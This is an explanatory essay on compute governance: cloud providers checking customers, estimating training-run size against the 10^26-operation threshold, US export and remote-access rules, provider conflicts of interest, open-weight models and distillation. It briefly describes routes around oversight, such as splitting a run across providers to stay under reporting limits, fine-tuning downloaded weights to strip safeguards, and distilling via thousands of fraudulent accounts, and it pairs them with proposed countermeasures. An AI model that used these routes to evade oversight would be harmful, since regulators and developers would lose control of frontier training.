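Heim and colleagues propose that providers do four jobs for regulators, much as banks check their customers for money laundering:

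- securing, by protecting models and data from thieves
- record-keeping, by storing information about who used how much computing power
- verifying, by checking that customers are who they claim to be and are doing what they declared
- enforcing, by limiting or cutting off customers that break the rules

Record-keeping is easiest for cloud providers because they already do it for billing. They can also easily cut off a customer, but they would struggle to cut off a particular model because they can't tell which model a customer is running. Their security is good enough to stop opportunistic thieves but probably not a government's hackers.

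Verifying and enforcing matter most for coordination. If developers agreed to limit their training runs, each would want to know that the others were keeping to the limit. A provider could confirm this from its own records without revealing the developers' methods, and could refuse to supply more chips to a developer that had reached the limit.

### An order for 24,000 chips

Suppose a customer reserves 24,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the most that the customer could do is

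24,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. At top speed, the customer's chips could perform about twice that many. At the 40 per cent of top speed assumed earlier, they would perform 8.3 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. The customer would cross it only if the chips averaged more than 48 per cent of top speed.

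A provider can use the bill to identify a customer that needs a closer look, and measurements from the chips to determine how much computing the customer did. It still has to find out whether the customer trained one large model, trained 20 small ones or served an existing model to the public. It could ask the customer what the computing is for and compare the answer with the pattern of use.

Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent of top speed. By the arithmetic above, about 38,000 would be enough, so a provider that set its trigger at 60,000 would miss some reportable runs.

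A customer could also split the work by training for 50 days with one provider, then copying the half-finished model to another and training for 50 more. Each provider would estimate about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. Criminals similarly break up large bank deposits to avoid a report. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also watch the rate of computing. Each provider would then see that the customer had twice the chips needed to reach 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at top speed, and could report this without seeing the whole run.

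### Who has to identify customers?

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring some of these checks. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report large AI training runs. The rule would also have let the commerce secretary restrict customers from certain countries (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024).

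The proposal was both too broad and too narrow for an AI safety agreement. It covered foreign customers who rented a single small server, which drew complaints about privacy and lost business. But it left out American customers, who include most of the frontier developers. They would have reported their own training runs to the government, and Heim and colleagues point out that nobody was responsible for checking those reports. The government also lacked clear authority to make a provider stop a dangerous training run.

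Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The proposal did not automatically lapse, because it also rested on an older order about foreign hackers, but it appears to have stalled. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a much weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily (IANS, 2026, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*).

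California also considered a rule that would have covered American customers. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required cloud providers to identify anyone who rented enough computing power to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The frontier AI law California later passed places its duties on developers rather than cloud providers.

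Since then, American politicians have concentrated on China. Export law covers the sale and movement of goods, but a company that rents a chip in Malaysia neither buys nor moves it. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East could therefore generally rent chips to Chinese companies that were not allowed to buy them. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an American agency was studying how widespread such rentals were, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to them.

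The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control such rentals directly. BIS would decide which countries, chips and uses to control. Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate had not voted on it by the end of July. The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

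BIS issued its November rule without waiting for the bill. The rule restricts rentals indirectly, by requiring a licence for the chips in the data centre. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around existing restrictions. The bill could still matter, because its Senate sponsors had argued that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access (Office of Senator McCormick (2025)), and a data centre that lost business might make the same argument in court.

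The European Union appears to have no equivalent customer check. Its AI Act regulates companies that supply models, and other EU rules require cloud providers to manage security risks. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use. These reports would reveal a site large enough for frontier training, but not who was training there.

If only one country imposed strict checks, developers could rent elsewhere, and some governments might keep their rules loose to attract them, as Ireland has attracted companies with low corporate taxes. Heim and colleagues suggest a "club" of countries that sells advanced chips only to places whose cloud providers apply its rules. They acknowledge that this could hurt American chipmakers and would work only while club members made the best chips.

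### Landlords in the race

Cloud providers would make better referees if they had no stake in the result. Several of them are building frontier models, own shares in other developers, or both. The table shows where five American developers get most of their computing power, based mainly on deals that companies had announced by the end of 2025:

| Developer | Main source of computing power | Suppliers with a stake in it |
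|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own data centres | None |
| Meta | Its own data centres, with some rented | None |
| xAI | Data centres of its parent company, SpaceX | SpaceX |
| OpenAI | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others | Microsoft, with about 27 per cent |
| Anthropic | Rented from Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Amazon and Google, with Microsoft due to invest |

Google supplies Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. Amazon and Microsoft also make their own models. Similar arrangements exist in China, where Alibaba rents out computing power, develops AI models and has invested in Moonshot.

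A cloud provider has a reason to overlook violations by a developer it partly owns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret training run would add $10 billion to a developer's value. A provider with a 27 per cent stake would gain $2.7 billion, on top of what the developer pays it for computing. If the provider had a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $27 billion to outweigh that gain. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such partnerships.

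A provider will be tempted to be too strict with a customer that is also a competitor. It could delay the rival's access to chips and call it a safety check. It could also learn from its records such things as when the rival started its largest training run and how many chips it used. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, such information makes developers cut corners when the race is close. And if several providers agreed to refuse a customer, they could face the same competition law that makes a pause risky for developers.

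Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, licences for large providers and rules that keep providers at a distance from their customers. They also mention using competition law to limit the closest partnerships. A simpler precaution would be to have providers only take measurements and leave decisions to an independent regulator. Google could report that Anthropic had reached a limit, but it would have no say in the response, and inspectors would check its figures.

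A rule that cloud providers enforced only on their customers would constrain OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, which has its own data centres, and so would give Google an advantage over the other two leaders. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that use their own data centres, but those companies would be reporting on themselves, so regulators would need inspectors or chip registries to check the reports. Developers that now rent could also avoid the rule by building their own data centres. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to build $50 billion worth.

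### Models that anyone can download

A provider can refuse to help train a model, but it has much less control once the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and mainly requires enough memory to hold the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 from 2025, takes up about 500 gigabytes if each parameter uses four bits. A single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes. Such a server has one three-thousandth of the chips in the earlier example's order, and thousands of companies and universities own something similar. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on the graphics card of a good gaming computer.

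Whoever has the weights can also train the model further, for instance to remove its safeguards. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to make the model, so it would fall below any threshold set for frontier training. The developer can't recall the weights or find out who has copies.

Cloud providers keep some influence over how widely people use such a model. One server can run a few copies, but someone who wanted a hundred thousand AI agents working at once would need a large data centre or many rented machines. Heim and colleagues note that the computing power a customer uses to run a model roughly indicates how many copies are running and how fast. This helps against dangers that depend on scale, such as a flood of automated hacking, but much less against a person who needs only a few good answers about how to make a biological weapon.

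Barnett and Scher expect that if governments do little, developers will probably release highly capable models openly, and they doubt that better defences could keep up with every misuse. If they are right, cloud providers would have to act before a dangerous model is finished. An agreement among the leading developers would also have to cover trailing developers that publish their weights. Otherwise, the leaders' restraint would delay the release of such a model by only a few months.

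### Learning from a rival's answers

Developers can also get around the chokepoint through distillation. They send a stronger model a large number of questions and train their own model to give similar answers. The new model can pick up skills that the stronger model's developer used far more computing power to produce.

Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), or two billion tokens in all. At a price of $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $20,000. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. If the student uses 100 billion parameters for each token, the total is

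6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations

This much computation is about one 80,000th of the 10²⁶ threshold. Eight H100s could do it in four or five days at 40 per cent of top speed, and no cloud provider would notice. But the developer needs a good model to start with, and making that model still takes many chips and skilled people. Distillation can therefore explain only part of how followers keep up.

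*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers often use it to make small versions of their own models. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers' use of distillation to build competing models.

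People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. Both sides have an interest in their answers, since an American official can use distillation to explain why chip controls haven't produced a larger lead, and Chinese developers would like credit for their own research. None of these statements includes a measurement that would settle the question.

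The answer affects how long American companies could pause before Chinese ones overtook them. A good test would be whether the gap widened after American companies blocked most of the copying. Tighter chip controls could slow Chinese developers at the same time, so the gap would also have to widen most in the skills they had been copying.

The companies that sell access to the stronger model are better placed than cloud providers to stop distillation, because they can see the questions and answers. They can look for accounts that ask thousands of similar questions, verify large customers and hide the model's reasoning. But a copier can spread its questions over many accounts. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is fewer than 700 exchanges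 per account on average, so each account could pass for a busy customer.

If Anthropic blocks someone who is copying its models, the copier can turn to OpenAI or Google, so the leading developers would do better to share what they know about suspicious accounts. This is easier to agree on than a slowdown, because each company already wants to stop rivals from copying its models and can help the others without giving up its competitive position.
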